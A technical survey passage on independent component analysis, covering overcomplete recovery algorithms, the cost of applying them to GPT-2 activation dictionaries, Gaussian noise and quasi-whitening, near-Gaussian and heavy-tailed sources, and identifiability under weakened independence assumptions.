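In two dimensions, this works for two columns but can fail for three. The symmetric $2\times2$ matrices with trace one and no negative eigenvalues form a disc, with the rank-one matrices on its edge. If the mixing matrix has two unit columns, $\mathcal W$ intersects the disc in a line segment with ends $a_1a_1^{\mathsf T}$ and $a_2a_2^{\mathsf T}$. A linear function reaches its maximum at one of the ends, so the program returns a column. With three columns, $\mathcal W$ contains the whole disc, so the maximum can lie anywhere on the edge.

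In higher dimensions, Podosinnikova and colleagues proved that the program finds a column with high probability when $m < (2-\varepsilon)\,d\log d$. The theorem covers the recovery of only one column and holds in the limit of large $d$. It assumes random unit columns, a random rank-one $G$ and exact knowledge of $\mathcal W$. Based on simulations in 10 to 50 dimensions, with 50 runs for each size, they conjecture that the true limit on $m$ is about $d^2/4$.

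To find the other columns, OverICA solves the program repeatedly with different choices of $G$, clusters the results and keeps the tight clusters. It then excludes the columns it has found and searches for the rest. An error in one column can carry over to later ones.

With 30 uniform sources in 15 dimensions and up to 210,000 observations, OverICA was slightly more accurate than FOOBI. Fourier PCA, which has the strongest finite-sample guarantee, had the largest errors, probably because it estimates fourth derivatives. OverICA needs a finite moment generating function, which heavy-tailed sources may lack. This drawback could not appear in these tests because uniform sources are bounded.

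### One Gaussian source

FOOBI and Fourier PCA with fourth derivatives both miss the column of a Gaussian source, whose fourth cumulant and fourth derivative are zero. Wang and Seigal's algorithm finds this column in a separate step. It first decomposes the fourth-order cumulant tensor to get the other $m-1$ columns. It then chooses a unit vector $v$ and coefficients $l_j$ to minimise

$$\Big\lVert C - \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}l_j\,a_ja_j^{\mathsf T} - l_m\,vv^{\mathsf T}\Big\rVert,$$

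where $C$ is the covariance matrix. By the uniqueness result in the previous section, with exact cumulants only the missing column brings this to zero.

Wang and Seigal search for the minimum from a random starting point with Powell's method, which needs no derivatives. They apply the algorithm to image patches of 49 pixels and to measurements of 11 proteins. On real data they keep the best of ten runs. The uniqueness result does not show that the search will find the column or how many observations it needs.

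They know of no earlier algorithm for this setting. OverICA's program might also work, even though its derivation assumes non-Gaussian sources. A Gaussian source has a constant but nonzero second derivative, so its column still contributes to the space $\mathcal W$.

| Method | Condition on the columns | Number of sources | Statistics | Guarantee for finite samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Incoherent, with rough initial estimates | Fewer than order $d^2$ | Fourth-order cumulants | Yes |
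| Fourier PCA | Independent $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ | $d(d+1)/2$ | Fourth derivatives at two points | Yes, with a very large bound |
| FOOBI | Independent minors | About $0.41d^2$ | Fourth-order cumulants | No |
| Sum of squares | Random | About $d^{1.5}$ | Third-order tensor | Tolerates errors in the tensor |
| OverICA | Random | $2d\log d$ proved for one column, $d^2/4$ conjectured | Second derivatives at many points | No |
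| Wang and Seigal | Generic, one Gaussian source | $d(d-1)/2$ | Covariance and fourth-order cumulants | No |

### Mixtures that are hard for every algorithm

Some overcomplete mixtures need so many observations that no algorithm can recover them in practice. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study $m$ columns in the plane with equal angles between them, as in the example with three Laplace sources. They assume that everything, including the distribution of the sources, is known except a common rotation of the columns. With ten sources, the columns are 18 degrees apart. If each source has excess kurtosis 4, any method that estimates the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with at least 75 percent probability, whatever the true rotation is, needs about 60 million observations.

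When the columns of the mixing matrix are arranged symmetrically, the number of samples needed to recover it grows exponentially with the number of sources, because rotating the columns leaves the lower-order cumulants unchanged. For ten sources, the first cumulants that depend on the rotation have order 20.

Xiao and colleagues also give an estimator that needs at most about 256 times as many observations as their lower bound. An observation at distance $R$ from the origin and angle $\psi$ contributes $B(R)\,e^{2im\psi}$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit and $B$ is a weight computed from the known source distribution. The angle of the average, divided by $2m$, estimates the rotation. The weights matter because the pattern in the angles can reverse its sign at different distances. In simulations with three to five sources, at a sample size where the weighted estimator succeeded in 75 to 78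 percent of runs, the unweighted average succeeded in 48 to 65 percent. (The preprint acknowledges ChatGPT's help in developing and checking the proofs.)

These results show that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recover every identifiable matrix from a number of observations polynomial in $m$. They concern two dimensions and don't imply that recovering 24,576 columns in 768 dimensions is equally hard.

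### Could any of these run on a language model?

Podosinnikova and colleagues compared three of the algorithms by how their memory use and running time grow with $d$, $m$ and the number of observations $n$. In the table, $s$ is the number of points at which OverICA computes a Hessian, here set to $2m$. The last column applies their formulas to a dictionary of 24,576 directions for GPT-2 small, ignoring constant factors.

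| Method | Memory | Time | Largest test in their paper | Numbers to store for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOOBI | $d^4m^2 + m^4$ | $nd^4 + m^2d^4 + m^6$ | 60 sources in 10 dimensions, exact statistics | $2\times10^{20}$ |
| Fourier PCA | $d^4$ | $nd^4$ | 30 sources in 15 dimensions | $3.5\times10^{11}$ |
| OverICA | $sd^2$ | $nsd^2$ | 150 sources in 49 dimensions | $2.9\times10^{10}$ |

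FOOBI is infeasible because the $m^6$ term alone requires about $2\times10^{26}$ operations, which would take roughly 7,000 years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

A large server can hold the tensor that Fourier PCA uses, because the symmetry of $F(u)$ reduces its $3.5\times10^{11}$ entries to about $9\times10^{10}$ complex numbers, or 700 gigabytes. Estimating the entries accurately is harder. In whitened data with 24,576 similar columns, a Laplace source contributes about $5\times10^{-9}$ to a typical entry of the fourth-order cumulant tensor. With 400 million tokens, the sampling error of an entry is about $5\times10^{-5}$, ten thousand times larger. An algorithm could still detect a column by combining many entries, but the known bounds require far more samples to guarantee that it would.

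OverICA could probably run. Its Hessians would occupy about 116 gigabytes, and computing them from a million activations would take about $3\times10^{16}$ multiplications. The second stage runs up to about 5,000 iterations per column, or roughly $2\times10^{18}$ multiplications for the whole dictionary, which would take about two days at $10^{13}$ per second. The largest published run used 6.76 million image patches and took about two hours on a laptop. The true columns for those patches are unknown, so the run doesn't test OverICA's accuracy.

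But the OverICA theorem would not cover such a run, because in 768 dimensions $2d\log d$ is about 10,200, less than half the size of the dictionary. The conjectured limit of $d^2/4$, about 147,000, would be enough, but only with exact knowledge of $\mathcal W$ and random columns. The algorithm would also have to find thousands of columns in succession without accumulating errors.

Power iteration needs by far the least computation and memory, because each update takes only about $nd$ multiplications and no stored tensor. With this many columns, it would need to start from a rough estimate of each one. The directions of a trained sparse autoencoder are an obvious choice, but the guarantee would apply only if they were already close to the true columns.

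## How much noise, near-Gaussianity and sampling error can recovery tolerate?

Estimating an identifiable mixing matrix may still take an impractical number of observations. Mixtures of Laplace sources and of almost Gaussian sources are both identifiable, but the almost Gaussian mixture can need ten thousand times as many observations.

### Gaussian noise

Suppose the microphones add Gaussian noise, so that $x = As + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent of the sources and has unknown covariance $\Sigma$. The noise is itself a mixture of Gaussian sources, so by Rao's theorem the distribution of $x$ still determines the columns of $A$ that belong to non-Gaussian sources, even in overcomplete mixtures. The noise changes the covariance to $C = AA^{\mathsf T} + \Sigma$, but the cumulants above order two are the same as those of $As$.

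What we lose is the boundary between source and noise. If $r$ is a vector of independent Gaussian variables, then

$$A(s+r) + \eta = As + (Ar+\eta),$$

so the same data fit a model with noisier sources and a model with more noise. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions*, conclude that nobody can recover the source values from noisy data, even with the exact matrix. Forré shows that the data do determine the distributions of the sources if we assume that no source contains an independent Gaussian part. The standard super-Gaussian models satisfy this assumption, but the values behind a single observation remain uncertain.

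In the earlier example with two uniform sources and the columns $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, suppose that each microphone adds independent noise of variance one. Applying $A^{-1}$ to the data gives $s + A^{-1}\eta$, in which the first source has only 1.6 times the variance of its noise. Using the weights $C^{-1}a_1$ instead lets through a little of the other source but reduces the noise, so the first source has about 2.2 times the combined variance of the noise and the other source. These weights depend only on the column $a_1$ and the covariance of the data, so we can use them without knowing $\Sigma$. *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA* (2015) combines optimal estimates of this kind with an algorithm for finding the matrix.

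Noise also breaks ordinary whitening. In the example, it changes the covariance from $\begin{pmatrix}13&7\\7&5\end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix}14&7\\7&6\end{pmatrix}$. After whitening with the noisy covariance, the two mixing columns are about 71 degrees apart instead of 90. An algorithm that returns perpendicular directions will therefore have an error of at least 9 degrees in at least one of them, measured in whitened coordinates, however much data it has.

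### Quasi-whitening

The remedy is to make the columns perpendicular using a matrix that the noise does not affect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise*, take it from the fourth-order cumulants. Multiplying two of their four indices by a vector $u$ gives

$$M = \sum_j\kappa_4(s_j)\,(u^{\mathsf T}a_j)^2\,a_ja_j^{\mathsf T} = ADA^{\mathsf T},$$

where $D$ is diagonal. Up to a constant, $M$ is the Hessian of the fourth cumulant of $u^{\mathsf T}x$. If all the kurtoses have the same sign, we can write $M$ (or $-M$) as $BB^{\mathsf T}$ and multiply the data by $B^{-1}$. The columns become perpendicular, though not of equal length, which is why the step is called quasi-whitening.

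In the example, $u = (1,0)$ gives the matrix $T_{11}$ from the section on cumulants, which is $-1.2$ times $\begin{pmatrix}97&43\\43&25\end{pmatrix}$. If we drop the factor of $-1.2$, quasi-whitening turns the columns of the mixing matrix into perpendicular vectors of length $1/2$ and $1/3$, whatever the noise covariance is. A search for the extreme values of the fourth cumulant then finds their directions. *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012) notes that existing cumulant-based methods need only fairly simple changes to work on data in this form.

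Arora and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs a number of observations polynomial in the dimension and in the inverse of the target error. This number also depends on the size of $A$ and $\Sigma$, and it grows as $A$ gets closer to singular. They assume that $A$ is square and that the sources have a fourth moment below that of a Gaussian, with fair coin flips as the main case. They knew of no earlier algorithm with a guarantee for Gaussian noise.

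Arora and colleagues also found that errors can build up when columns are found one at a time. The usual method restricts each new search to the directions perpendicular to the columns already found, so errors in those columns carry over, and the error in the last column can be exponentially larger than in the first. They use this restricted search only to get close to a new column, then search again from that point in the full space, which removes most of the carried-over error.

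If some sources are super-Gaussian and others sub-Gaussian, $M$ has eigenvalues of both signs and no real $B$ exists. The pseudo-Euclidean method (PEGI) avoids the factorisation. Write $f(v)$ for the fourth cumulant of $v^{\mathsf T}x$. PEGI repeats

$$v \leftarrow \nabla f(M^{-1}v), \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $v = \sum_j\alpha_ja_j$, the first step replaces $\alpha_j$ by a multiple of $\kappa_4(s_j)\,(\alpha_j/D_{jj})^3$. This cubes the coefficients, as FastICA does, but without whitening. Goyal and colleagues barely had to change Fourier PCA to handle noise in the overcomplete case, because Gaussian noise contributes nothing to the fourth derivatives it uses.

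### Choosing between estimates

No single contrast function suits every source, and with real data we cannot compare the estimates with the true matrix. Kumar and colleagues propose a score that measures how close an estimate comes to separating the sources despite the noise. Let $F$ be an estimated unmixing matrix, $y = Fx$ its outputs and $\Gamma = FCF^{\mathsf T}$ their covariance. Without noise, the outputs of a correct $F$ are independent, so their joint characteristic function is the product of the separate ones. Noise makes the outputs dependent even if $F$ is correct. The score therefore compares

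$$E\big[e^{it^{\mathsf T}y}\big]\,e^{-\frac12t^{\mathsf T}\mathrm{diag}(\Gamma)t} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \prod_jE\big[e^{it_jy_j}\big]\,e^{-\frac12t^{\mathsf T}\Gamma t},$$

averaging the difference over random vectors $t$. For a correct $F$, the noise contributes the same Gaussian factor to both expressions, so they are equal. Everything in the formula can be estimated from the data.

The score is hard to optimise directly, so Kumar and colleagues run several algorithms and keep the result with the best score. The table gives median errors over 100 runs with five on-off sources, 100,000 observations and a noise variance of about 0.2 per dimension. The error is zero for perfect recovery. CHF is Kumar and colleagues' own method, based on the characteristic function.

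| Excess kurtosis of the sources | PEGI | FastICA | CHF | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 994 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 1.524 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.13 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 1.802 | did not converge | 0.029 | 0.023 |

PEGI necessarily fails when the kurtosis is zero. CHF fails for sources that are active only once in a thousand observations, because their characteristic function is almost constant. Selecting the estimate by its score gave a good result in both cases.

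Correcting for noise is not always worthwhile in small samples. With nine sources of three kinds, a method that ignores the noise had the lowest error up to about 10,000 observations. With more observations, its bias outweighed its smaller sampling error, and CHF had lower error.

### Sources that are almost Gaussian

Higher cumulants are unaffected by Gaussian noise only on average. In a finite sample, noise adds sampling error without adding any signal. Consider a source with variance one that gets 10 percent of its variance from a Laplace variable $\ell$ and the rest from an independent Gaussian $z$:

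$$s = \sqrt{0.1}\,\ell + \sqrt{0.9}\,z.$$

We could equally call this a weak Laplace source with Gaussian noise. Its excess kurtosis is $0.1^2\times3 = 0.03$. The standard error is about $\sqrt{24/n}$, as given in the section on Gaussian sources, so 0.03 is two standard errors from zero when $n$ is about 107,000. Even with that many observations, about half of all samples would give an estimate below two standard errors.

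| Share of variance from the Laplace variable | Excess kurtosis | Observations for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 6,700 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 107,000 |
| 5% | 0.0075 | 1.7 million |
| 1% | 0.0003 | 1.1 billion |

Halving the share multiplies the number of observations needed by 16, because the kurtosis is proportional to the square of the share and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the kurtosis.

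These figures assume that we already know which direction to test. To find the directions, suppose we have two such sources in whitened data and our axes are off by a small angle $\theta$. The cross-cumulants $c_{31}$ and $c_{13}$ are then about $\kappa\theta$ and $-\kappa\theta$, and each has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{6/n}$. Combining them gives an estimate of $\theta$ with a standard error of about

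$$\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac3n}\ \text{radians}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.03$ and 107,000 observations, the standard error is about 10 degrees. A random guess would be off by 22.5 degrees on average, since the error can't exceed 45 degrees. Reducing the standard error to one degree would take about 11 million observations.

Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, study a different kind of near-Gaussian source, in which each value comes from a fixed non-Gaussian distribution with probability $\beta$ and from a Gaussian otherwise. Non-Gaussianity is much easier to detect in this mixture than in a sum of the two. If a source is Laplace 10 percent of the time and Gaussian the rest, both with variance one, its excess kurtosis is 0.3 rather than 0.03, which is two standard errors from zero with about a thousand observations.

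They let $\beta$ shrink as the sample grows. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the observed distribution function ends up as close to the prediction from a wrong matrix $B$ with $BB^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T}$ as to the prediction from the true matrix $A$. This suggests that only $AA^{\mathsf T}$ can be recovered, as with Gaussian sources, although $A$ is identifiable at every fixed $\beta > 0$. If $\beta$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the two matrices can be distinguished under a further condition. Ignoring constants, a million observations would need more than about a thousand non-Gaussian values of each source.

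In simulations with two sources and up to 50,000 observations, the results agreed with the theory when $\beta$ was $n^{-0.25}$, $n^{-0.5}$ or $n^{-0.75}$. They were less clear when $\beta$ was between $n^{-0.3}$ and $n^{-0.5}$. Sokol and colleagues attribute this to the sample size needed to see the limit, which grows exponentially as the exponent approaches $-0.5$.

The $1/\sqrt n$ limit relies on a distance between distribution functions that is not very sensitive to rare extreme values, so the limit need not apply to every method. If the non-Gaussian values are very large, a few outliers lying along a column of the mixing matrix can reveal its direction.

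### Sample size in high dimensions

With many sources, small errors against each of the other columns add up. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, proved that estimating every column of a square mixture to within an angle of about $\varepsilon$ takes a number of observations proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, and that this many are enough. They assume that we know the covariance, so that we can whiten exactly. Every source must have slightly more than eight finite moments and a kurtosis bounded away from zero. (They mention that one source with zero kurtosis would do no harm.)

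The assumption about kurtosis hides a large constant factor in the required sample size. Summing the errors from the two-source formula over the other 767 columns, we find that sources with excess kurtosis 0.03 in 768 dimensions need about 256 million observations for an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

The estimator that attains the optimum is impractical because it starts by estimating the kurtosis separately in a number of directions that grows exponentially with $d$. Auddy and Yuan proved that maximising the sample kurtosis instead fails if $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$, because the direction that maximises it is then almost perpendicular to every column of the mixing matrix.

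In high dimensions, every observation is an outlier in its own direction. A whitened observation has length about $\sqrt d$. When we project the data onto its direction, the fourth power of its projection is about $d^2$, which adds about $d^2/n$ to the sample fourth moment. With 10,000 observations in 768 dimensions, this is about 59, far more than the excess kurtosis of 3 that a Laplace source would give. The direction that maximizes sample kurtosis therefore tends to follow individual observations rather than sources.

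Better estimates of the kurtosis avoid this problem, but they still need about $d^2$ observations. Auddy and Yuan proved that any algorithm whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree up to about $\log d$ needs this many, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the matrix consistently. This class includes power iteration and many other fast methods, but not all of them. The same gap between $d$ and $d^2$ appeared in non-Gaussian component analysis for a single Laplace source.

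It matters only for coarse estimates, because $d/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $d^2$ once $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\sqrt d$. In 768 dimensions, this threshold is about 2 degrees. Greater accuracy requires more than $d^2$ observations anyway, or about 590,000, ignoring constants.

Auddy and Yuan also give a practical algorithm that reaches this limit, which is FastICA with a better starting point. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has an overlap of only about 0.12 with the nearest column, and the best of a million random directions reaches only about 0.22. FastICA would still converge from such a weak start if expectations were exact, but sampling error can be larger than the useful part of the update. For Laplace sources, the useful part of the first update has length about $3\sqrt{15}/d$, and the sampling error has length about $\sqrt{15d/n}$. The first step is therefore mostly noise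 unless $n$ exceeds about $d^3/9$, or 50 million in 768 dimensions.

To find a better start, they multiply two indices of the estimated fourth-order cumulant tensor by a random matrix $G$. Without sampling error, the result would be

$$\sum_j\kappa_4(s_j)\,(a_j^{\mathsf T}Ga_j)\,a_ja_j^{\mathsf T},$$

which has the columns as its eigenvectors. The random weights separate the eigenvalues even when all the kurtoses are equal, and repeating the step with new matrices makes it likely that one eigenvalue stands out clearly. The moment estimates limit the influence of extreme values.

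Recovery may be easier on real data than in the simplest models. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) ran FastICA on patches of ImageNet photographs. The algorithm had not yet recovered a non-Gaussian direction when the number of samples was proportional to $d$, but it did at about $d^2$. The paper attributes the faster recovery to the strong non-Gaussianity of images.

### Heavy tails and outliers

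Extreme values can come from the sources themselves or from faults in the data. They affect ICA in different ways.

The extreme values of a heavy-tailed source are informative, because an observation dominated by one source lies almost exactly along that source's column. But the fourth moment may be infinite, and then the sample kurtosis does not converge. *Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis* (Anderson, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) gave a provably efficient algorithm for square mixtures that needs only slightly more than a finite first moment. If the columns are perpendicular, no moments need to be finite. Existing algorithms for such sources were too slow to use, so *Heavy-Tailed Analogues of the Covariance Matrix for ICA* (Anderson, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) gave a practical replacement. It makes the columns perpendicular using a convex body computed from first moments in place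 of the covariance.

They also found that some methods based on the covariance still work when the variance is infinite. Cauchy sources are one example. The sample covariance of the data is $A\widehat SA^{\mathsf T}$, where $\widehat S$ is the sample covariance of the sources. Two independent Cauchy sources rarely take extreme values in the same observation, so the diagonal entries of $\widehat S$ grow much faster with the sample size $n$ than the off-diagonal entries. After rescaling, $\widehat S$ is close to a diagonal matrix, which is all that quasi-whitening requires.

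A faulty measurement need not lie along any column of the mixing matrix. A single reading ten standard deviations from the mean adds 1 to the sample kurtosis of 10,000 observations, which is twenty times the standard error for Gaussian data. FastICA with the kurtosis rule may then return the direction of the faulty reading as a source. A kurtosis that depends on one or two observations is suspicious, and removing them and rerunning the algorithm is a quick test.

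### What stability checks can detect

Restarting an algorithm on the same data tests how much of its error comes from the search. When Kumar and colleagues ran CHF 40 times on 10,000 observations with one random start each, the error averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.51. Keeping the best-scoring of 30 starts lowered the average to 0.39 and the standard deviation to 0.34. The remaining error is too large to come from poor starting points alone.

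Bootstrap samples can make a false component look stable, especially when $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$. Each observation appears in about 63 percent of the samples, so a component that follows a single observation can recur in many of them. It cannot recur in the other half of a split sample, because that half does not contain the observation. Gaussian data of the same size can again serve as a benchmark, showing how much kurtosis the search finds by chance.

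None of these comparisons detects a bias that all samples share. In the noisy example with two microphones, ordinary whitening puts the columns at 71 degrees in every large sample. Restarts, bootstrap samples and separate halves would all give nearly the same wrong directions, and they would agree more closely with more data. Detecting the error requires a method or score that allows for the noise.

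## How far can the independence assumption be relaxed?

Whitening a square mixture of $d$ sources leaves $d(d-1)/2$ unknown angles, while independence imposes infinitely many conditions. Far fewer conditions are enough to determine the angles, so the sources may depend on one another in many ways without making the mixing matrix ambiguous. The theorems below all concern square mixtures.

### Independent groups of dependent sources

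In 1998 Jean-François Cardoso proposed sorting the sources into groups. Sources in different groups are independent, but those in the same group may depend on each other in any way. Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer developed the idea in 2000 as independent subspace analysis.

Two sources that lie on a circle, $s_1 = \sqrt2\cos\phi$ and $s_2 = \sqrt2\sin\phi$ with $\phi$ uniform, are uncorrelated, but each determines the other up to sign. Rotating the pair leaves its distribution unchanged, so the columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ cannot be identified from any amount of data. If the pair is independent of all other sources, the plane that the two columns span can still be identified. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* states that, in whitened coordinates, the sources are determined up to the order of the groups and an orthogonal transformation within each group. With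 100 sources in 25 groups of four, 150 of the 4,950 angles that specify the rotation remain unknown.

The subspaces are unique only if the groups are irreducible, meaning that no linear change of coordinates splits a group into independent parts. Otherwise we could group four independent sources as $\{s_1,s_2\}$ and $\{s_3,s_4\}$ or as $\{s_1,s_3\}$ and $\{s_2,s_4\}$, which gives different planes. Fabian Theis proved in 2006 that the decomposition into irreducible groups is unique if the data have finite variance and no independent Gaussian component. The group sizes need not be known in advance.

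Cardoso conjectured that one can find the groups by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its outputs. This works under a condition on the entropy $H$ of the sources. Suppose the algorithm minimises the sum of the entropies of its outputs, which for whitened data is the same as minimising their mutual information. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* requires that the sources $u_1, u_2, \dots$ within each group satisfy

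$$H\Big(\sum_iw_iu_i\Big) \ge \sum_iw_i^2\,H(u_i)$$

for every unit vector $w$. Independent variables always satisfy this inequality. An output $y_j = \sum_iq_{ji}s_i$ is a sum of independent parts, one from each group, so we can apply the inequality first between the groups and then within them. This gives $H(y_j) \ge \sum_iq_{ji}^2H(s_i)$. The matrix of the $q_{ji}$ is orthogonal, so the squares in each of its columns add up to one, and the total entropy of the outputs is at least that of the sources. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, show that the method works for elliptically symmetric groups and for two-dimensional groups that a 90-degree rotation leaves unchanged.

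Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied independent subspace analysis to patches of natural images. The length of a patch's projection onto a learned subspace depended on the orientation of an edge in the patch but changed little when the edge moved slightly. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond similarly.

### Sources whose magnitudes vary together

Topographic ICA, which Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Mika Inki introduced in 2001, has no sharp boundaries between groups. It arranges the sources on a grid and lets neighbours share their level of activity:

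$$s_i = \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

In this model, each source is $s_i = \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance one. The scales $\sigma_i$ are positive and independent of the $\varepsilon_i$, but neighbouring scales depend on each other. Neighbouring sources are still uncorrelated, because $E[s_1s_2] = E[\sigma_1\sigma_2]\,E[\varepsilon_1]\,E[\varepsilon_2] = 0$. Their squares have covariance $E[\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2] - E[\sigma_1^2]\,E[\sigma_2^2]$, which is positive if the squared scales are positively correlated. When one source is large in magnitude, its neighbour is then more likely to be large too, but we can't use the first source to predict the neighbour's sign.

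The method found small oriented edges in patches of natural images, much as ordinary ICA does. Neighbouring edges on its grid had similar positions, orientations and spatial frequencies, whereas ordinary ICA returns edges in an arbitrary order.

### Zero patterns in the cumulants

Topographic ICA was introduced without a proof that its mixing matrix is identifiable. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) supplied one in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* by studying which entries of the sources' cumulant tensors must be zero. Independence makes every off-diagonal entry zero at every order, but they showed that the mixing matrix is identifiable if the off-diagonal entries are zero at a single order $k \ge 3$ and at most one source has a zero $k$-th cumulant.

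At order three, this covers all sources that are mean independent, meaning that $E[s_i \mid \text{all other sources}] = 0$ for every $i$. If $i$ differs from $j$ and $k$, then

$$E[s_is_js_k] = E\big[s_js_k\,E[s_i \mid \text{all other sources}]\big] = 0.$$

Topographic sources are mean independent, since $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given all the scales and the other $\varepsilon_j$. Third-order cumulants therefore determine the matrix if at most one $\varepsilon_i$ has zero skewness.

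Symmetric sources require order four, where mean independence allows entries of the form $\kappa_{iijj}$ as well as the diagonal ones. Mesters and Zwiernik prove identifiability by induction on the order, but at order four there is a shorter argument. Let $S$ be the matrix with entries

$$S_{jk} = E\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\,s_js_k\big].$$

For mean-independent sources, $S$ is diagonal. If a rotation $Q$ gives another set of mean-independent sources, $QSQ^{\mathsf T}$ is diagonal too. When the diagonal entries of $S$ are distinct, $Q$ can therefore only reorder the sources and change their signs. The columns of the whitened mixing matrix are then the eigenvectors of $E[\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2\,\tilde x\tilde x^{\mathsf T}]$, which is easy to estimate. If all sources share one scale $\sigma$, the diagonal entries are distinct only if the fourth moments of the $\varepsilon_i$ are distinct.

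### Pairwise mean independence

Ribot and colleagues weaken the assumption further. Sources are pairwise mean independent if

$$E[s_i \mid s_j] = E[s_i] \quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

No single source may predict the average value of another, but two sources together may predict a third. With sources of mean zero, $E[s_is_j^{k-1}] = E\big[s_j^{k-1}E[s_i \mid s_j]\big] = 0$, and it follows that

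$$\kappa_{ijj\dots j} = 0 \quad\text{for all } i \ne j$$

at every order for which the moments exist. Conversely, if the moment generating function is finite near zero and this pattern holds at every order, the sources are pairwise mean independent.

| Assumption | Fourth-order cumulants that may be non-zero | Number for ten sources |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | $\kappa_{iiii}$ | 10 |
| Mean independence | also $\kappa_{iijj}$ | 55 |
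| Pairwise mean independence | also $\kappa_{iijk}$ and $\kappa_{ijkl}$ | 625 |
| Uncorrelated sources | all | 715 |

With ten sources, pairwise mean independence sets only 90 of the 715 entries to zero, which gives two conditions for each of the 45 unknown angles.

A unit vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a symmetric tensor if contracting all but one of the tensor's indices with $v$ gives a multiple of $v$. Because of the zeros above, every coordinate axis is an eigenvector of the source cumulant tensor, so in whitened data every column of the mixing matrix is an eigenvector of the observed cumulant tensor. The columns are also fixed points of FastICA for every choice of the function $g$, because $E[s_i\,g(s_j)] = 0$ for $i \neq j$.

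*Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proved that a generic symmetric tensor with an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors has only one such basis, up to sign, as Mesters and Zwiernik had conjectured. A tensor with a second basis would have to satisfy additional polynomial equations. These equations fail for the tensor of independent sources with different non-zero cumulants, whose basis is unique, so they fail for almost all tensors with an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors. The mixing matrix is therefore identifiable for generic pairwise mean independent sources.

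### When the sources are not generic

Under independence, identifiability fails only for mixtures with two or more Gaussian sources. Under pairwise mean independence, it also fails for other mixtures, because the pair on the circle and every other distribution that rotations leave unchanged satisfy this condition.

For two sources, Ribot and colleagues show that third-order cumulants determine the axes if and only if at most one of the two third cumulants is zero. Fourth-order cumulants determine them if and only if the two fourth cumulants are different. The earlier example of two Laplace sources shows why equal fourth cumulants are a problem. After a rotation by 45 degrees, $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_1,y_2)$ was zero and only $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2)$ revealed the mixing. Pairwise mean independence allows $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2)$ to be non-zero, so it cannot rule out the rotated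 pair.

Higher orders do not help in this case. If two independent sources have the same symmetric distribution, exchanging them reverses their difference but not their sum, so the difference has mean zero given the sum. Exchanging them and changing both signs reverses the sum but not the difference, so the sum has mean zero given the difference. The rotated pair is therefore also pairwise mean independent.

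Ribot and colleagues state the same tests for any number of sources: at most one zero third cumulant, or fourth cumulants that are all distinct. Their proof reduces the problem to pairs, and this step fails for three sources. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be independent coin flips with values $\pm1$, and let $q_3 = -q_1q_2$, so that any two of the three are independent. Add an independent exponential variable, shifted to mean zero, to each. The resulting sources are pairwise independent and each has third cumulant 2, but $E[s_1s_2s_3] = -1$. The third cumulant of a projection $u^{\mathsf T}s$ is

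$$2\,(u_1^3+u_2^3+u_3^3-3u_1u_2u_3) = 2\,(u_1+u_2+u_3)\,(u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2-u_1u_2-u_2u_3-u_1u_3).$$

This depends only on the length of $u$ and on $u_1+u_2+u_3$, and a rotation about the direction $(1,1,1)$ changes neither. The third-order cumulants therefore do not determine the angle of such a rotation, even though none of the third cumulants is zero.

The test at order four fails as well. A tensor for which the fourth cumulant of $u^{\mathsf T}s$ is

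$$3(u_2^4-u_3^4) - 12u_1^2(u_2^2-u_3^2) - 12u_1u_2u_3(u_2-u_3)$$

has the distinct diagonal entries 0, 3 and $-3$. Its eigenvectors include the coordinate axes, but also the perpendicular directions $(1,2,2)$, $(2,1,-2)$ and $(2,-2,1)$. Such exceptions have measure zero, so the generic theorem still holds. They can't occur at order three for mean-independent sources, because Mesters and Zwiernik's condition is valid for any number of those.

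### Dropping one condition

Ribot and colleagues argue that pairwise mean independence cannot be weakened further. Suppose that the mean of $s_1$ does not depend on $s_2$, but the mean of $s_2$ depends on $s_1$. Then $\kappa_{12\dots2}$ is zero but $\kappa_{21\dots1}$ need not be, so only the second axis has to be an eigenvector.

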